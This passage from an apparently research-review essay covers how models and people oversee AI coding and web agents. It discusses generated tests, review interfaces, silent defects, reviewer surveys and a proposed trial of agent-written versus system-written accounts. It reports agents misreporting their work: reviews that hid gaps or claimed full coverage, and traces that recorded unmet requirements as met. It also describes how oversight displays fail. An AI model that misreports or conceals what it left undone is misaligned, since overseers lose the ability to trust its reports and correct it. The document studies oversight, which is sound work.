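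| Automatic checks, including generated tests | The checks, then Llama 3.1 8B | 59, by another agent | 80% | 67% |

A correct hint is much more useful than a general warning. The researchers removed one piece of logic from each of 15 correct patches. When the evidence named the missing piece, GPT-4.1's catch rate rose from 53% to 100%, and Llama's rose from 7% to 100%. An empty section with the same heading didn't produce this gain. So even a weak reviewer can use a correct hint, but somebody has to find what is missing first.

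Agents may be able to disclose what they left out. In one test, their self-reports revealed 19 of 24 omissions that the researchers had introduced. This is good evidence for asking agents to explain themselves, although the method depends on the agent being honest. But when Smyth and colleagues tested incomplete reviews, most of the reviews hid the gap or claimed full coverage.

Five of the six reviewers caught more defects and rejected fewer good patches when they had official test results. But patches counted as correct only if they passed those same tests, so the results showed reviewers the correct answer. Guo and colleagues present the result as an upper limit, since nobody has official tests for a new task.

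More surprisingly, some reviewers misread the answer. Qwen 2.5 72B still rejected 47% of acceptable patches. In a follow-up, the researchers examined 198 of its wrong rejections, and in 173 the model contradicted the evidence it had just cited. For example, it wrote that the official tests had failed while quoting the line showing that they had passed. The researchers conclude that when a check settles the matter, software should act on the result directly instead of asking a reviewer to interpret it.

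### Tests written for one patch

Without official tests, a review system has to produce its own. Guo and colleagues built one that works in stages:

1. It rejects a patch that changes nothing or that introduces an error which a program can detect without running the code.
2. A model reads the problem report and the patch, and writes a test for the requested behaviour.
3. The system runs the test on the original code. It keeps the test only if it fails there because the requested behaviour is missing.
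4. It runs the same test on the patched code, accepts the patch if the test passes and rejects it if the test fails.
5. If no usable test exists, Llama 3.1 8B reviews the patch.

The third step removes tests that would have passed anyway and therefore couldn't show that the patch fixed anything.

This system caught 76% of defects and rejected 66% of acceptable patches. On patches by a second agent, the figures were 80% and 67%. Both times, it rejected bad patches only slightly more often than good ones. Llama, the last step, caused 19 of the 21 false rejections, and 85 of the 121 patches reached it.

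The generated tests were also weak evidence of whether a patch was acceptable. Of the patches that passed one, 30% were acceptable, compared with about 26% of all patches in the set. Of those that failed one, 82% were defective, compared with 74% of all patches.

Some tests checked too little. One generated test passed because it covered only part of the required behaviour, and the code then failed the official tests. Others were too strict, and one rejected even the project's own correct solution. A reviewer who sees "test passed" therefore needs to know what the test covered.

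### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people, rather than models, checked an agent that uses a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's usual interface, Magentic-UI, shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots.

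In the first study, participants ran tasks themselves and could correct the agent. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another participant, who was ordering a pizza, read in the log that the agent had added three items to the cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

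For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, and a written summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the task's requirements, whether the agent had met each one, and the assumptions it had made. Participants then judged whether finished answers were correct.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time per task |
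|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Summary with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of these differences. Still, when participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The flowchart showed the process clearly but hid mistakes within the steps. Participants liked the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors.

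The third study compared Magentic-UI with a new interface based on the specification. The new interface marked each requirement with a green tick, yellow question mark or red cross, and linked it to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants used each interface for four tasks, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds instead of 271, though with so few people this could be due to chance. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 35 correct judgements out of 48 (73%) to 37 (77%). The published figures also imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the gain came entirely from accepting two more good answers with the new one.

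Participants' confidence changed more. When they accepted a wrong answer, they rated their confidence at 3.6 out of 7 with the old interface and 4.8 with the new one. The confidence interval for this difference only just excludes zero, so a larger study might find a much smaller effect. But if the difference is real, the new interface made it harder for people to notice their mistakes.

This may have happened because the researchers, who placed the ticks by hand, based them on the agent's own trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the requirement still got a green tick. The interface therefore made the agent's self-report look like the result of an inspection. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence.

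Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, and many did, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces. Several said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday life.

### Checks that pass

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made a visible check fail, and in two it had a "silent" defect that the checks didn't reveal. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

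They fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 79% of the failures. Their confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a manager couldn't use it to decide which work to check again.

Most participants did more than the required check. The researchers followed each attempt to see where it went wrong:

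| Stage | Attempts, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did at least one extra check | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a check aimed at the task's requirements.

One task was to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal the error, but someone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see a balance other than zero and know that something was wrong.

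When participants had evidence that could reveal the defect, they recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. This fits Guo and colleagues' finding that reviewers do well with a correct, specific hint. The 30 of 35 result doesn't show that everyone would do as well if someone else supplied the evidence, because skilled or careful people are more likely to think of the right test and so to have the evidence. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

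Participants also spent longer on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference is the time it takes to fix a defect. They seemed more alert just after seeing an obvious failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly afterwards, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the effect as suggestive.

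The results also depended heavily on the defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task and 8% in the hardest one. The 39% figure therefore describes this set of tasks and isn't an estimate of how often programmers catch errors at work.

### What reviewers say they demand

Reviewers say they are careful with AI-written code. For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, asking them matching questions about pull requests by people and by AI. Of these practitioners, 61% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes, and 11% said they require less.

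They also said that they want different evidence:

| Answer | Human-written change | AI-written change |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually enough to approve | 41% | 24% |
| Approve mainly after reasoning through the critical cases themselves | 29% | 55% |
| Block the change if some uncertainty remains | 19% | 44% |
| Run or inspect tests when checking difficult logic | 52% | 65% |

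When the author is an AI, survey respondents ranked running the code higher among the things they spend time on, and understanding the description lower. One wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code." Respondents reported using about the same number of checking methods for AI-written changes as for human-written ones, so the survey suggests that what people check changes more than how many methods they use.

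Rahman and colleagues also asked how willing respondents were to accept, without further explanation, a change that had passed automated tests. For changes meant to reorganise code without altering its behaviour, 146 respondents were less willing when an AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. The question about AI always came second, which can encourage contrasting answers, so the researchers treat the differences as upper limits.

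Experiments give less reason to think that the author's identity changes decisions. Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers to accept or reject proposed code revisions. They labelled each revision as written by a person or by AI, and varied the code's complexity. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary of the experiment, the label had no statistically supported effect, but greater complexity made developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions.

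*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) reports a similar result for labels. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code with randomly assigned labels for the author's seniority and AI use. Only the seniority label biased the ratings.

Older evidence is mixed. Rahman and colleagues also describe an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted changes slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. The machine was an automatic repair tool that predated current language models.

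The survey and the experiments don't necessarily contradict each other. Survey respondents were thinking of whole pull requests, whose code they would later have to maintain, while participants in Singh and colleagues' experiment judged single revisions. People may also describe the standard they believe in but apply a lower one, as developers who often approve agents' actions without close review seem to do. The findings on complexity are harder to reconcile. In the survey, 58% said the size of an AI-written change affects their initial trust, compared with 45% for a human-written one. Yet in the experiment, developers made more wrong approvals when the code was harder to follow.

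### What to put on the screen, and where

Reviewers overlook problems when they have to work out for themselves what is missing. This happened to the models that read a diff, the people who checked the aquarium price and the programmers who didn't think to test a refund. A review screen should therefore show both what the agent did and what nobody has confirmed, such as whether a backup exists.

The benefit of a log varied between studies. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer forbidden actions when they saw the original instruction and a full log. In the study by Guo and colleagues, full traces helped models only a little. The tasks probably explain the difference. Hossain and colleagues tested for actions that broke an instruction, which a log records, while Guo and colleagues mostly tested for missing work, which leaves no entry.

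Organising the evidence also doesn't guarantee better decisions. It sped up the search for errors on the web tasks, but unchecked warnings made models reject good patches, and unchecked ticks may have made people too confident. A screen should therefore distinguish "checked and true", "checked and false" and "not checked". If most items carry a warning, reviewers may reject good work or stop paying attention to the warnings.

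For the film editor, these findings suggest a prompt like this:

```
You asked:      "free up some space"
Effect:         permanently deletes 214 files (61 GB) from ~/video,
                including original footage in harbour/raw
Not confirmed:  whether a backup exists
                whether an editing project uses these files
Agent's reason: "Nobody has changed them for at least 180 days,
                so I assumed you no longer need them."
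More:           all 214 files | commands run so far
```

The prompt shows the effect first because it is the fact most likely to change the editor's answer. The open questions come next, instead of a tick that would hide them, because the editor can answer them. The agent's reason comes after the effect so that a sensible-sounding explanation doesn't influence how the editor reads the rest. The long material is available but doesn't fill the screen.

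This order is an inference, since none of the studies tested where on the screen each kind of evidence should go. Some evidence suggests that text beside code matters. Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, gave 173 programmers AI-written solutions with or without AI-written comments. The comments affected how closely participants' own submissions followed the AI's code, regardless of their expertise. But the experiment measured whether people adopted the code, which can be the right decision when the code is good.

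A short prompt can also leave out the one file that matters. Including `harbour/raw` depends on the software identifying original footage as something the editor would care about. If it chose three file names at random, the editor might see only old exports and approve the deletion.

### A trial that changes only the producer

No study discussed here kept the agent's action the same, varied who produced the evidence, and measured people's decisions. Guo and colleagues kept the patches the same, but their reviewers were models, and the content of the evidence changed along with its source. Caper's approver was also a model, and Weng tested no people. Hossain and colleagues tested people, but with prompts that contained different facts. In the last study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, both interfaces relied on the agent's trace. The experiments with labels changed who was said to have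 written the code, not who produced the evidence about it.

A trial could start with a few hundred real actions that agents took in ordinary work, such as deleting files, editing code and sending email. The researchers would run each action on a staged copy and record its effects to learn which actions went against the user's request. The agent would write its account when it acted, before anyone selected the action for the trial, so that any errors were its own. Software outside the agent would write another account from the recorded effects. Both accounts would have the same length limit and layout.

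The researchers would then assign each reviewer at random to one of four groups:

| Group | What the reviewer sees, besides the user's request |
|---|---|
| Command | The exact command or message |
| Agent | The command and the agent's account |
| Outside system | The command and the outside system's account |
| Both | The command and both accounts |

Each action would appear in all four groups, so a difference between groups couldn't come from one group getting easier actions. The main results would be the catch rate, over-rejection, time per decision and the reviewer's confidence. In the group with both accounts, half of the reviewers should see the agent's account first and the other half the outside system's, which would also test the effect of order.

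This comparison would reflect every difference between the two accounts, including their facts and mistakes. To test whether the named producer alone matters, researchers could give two more groups identical text, labelled "written by the agent" for one group and "recorded by the system" for the other. Some of these labels would be false, so the researchers would have to tell participants afterwards.

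The trial would need far more people than most of the studies above. For two groups with catch rates of `p1` and `p2`, the number of decisions about harmful actions in each group should be roughly:

```
decisions = 7.84 × (p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)) ÷ (p1 − p2)²
```

The factor 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. According to the formula, the trial needs about 390 decisions per group to distinguish a catch rate of 45% from one of 55%. Decisions by the same person resemble each other, so they provide less information than the same number of decisions by different people. If each reviewer judged six harmful actions and these decisions were slightly correlated (0.1), the researchers would need about 580 decisions per group, or 97 people in each of the four main groups and almost 400 in total.

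Reviewers also need a reason to avoid both kinds of mistake, so the researchers could pay them for each correct decision. If half of the actions are harmful, people will stay more alert than they would at work, where harm is rare. A second trial should therefore place a single harmful action late in a long session, as Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. Each person would then judge only one harmful action, so this trial would need about 390 people in each group.

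The researchers should report results separately for actions where the agent's account was accurate, left out the harm, or said something false. Suppose reviewers caught 80% of harmful actions when the agent's account revealed the harm and 20% when it didn't, but 60% either way with the outside system's account. The agent's account would then be better only if it revealed the harm in more than two-thirds of harmful actions. A trial can measure the three catch rates, but measuring how often agents reveal the harm requires a random sample of ordinary work.
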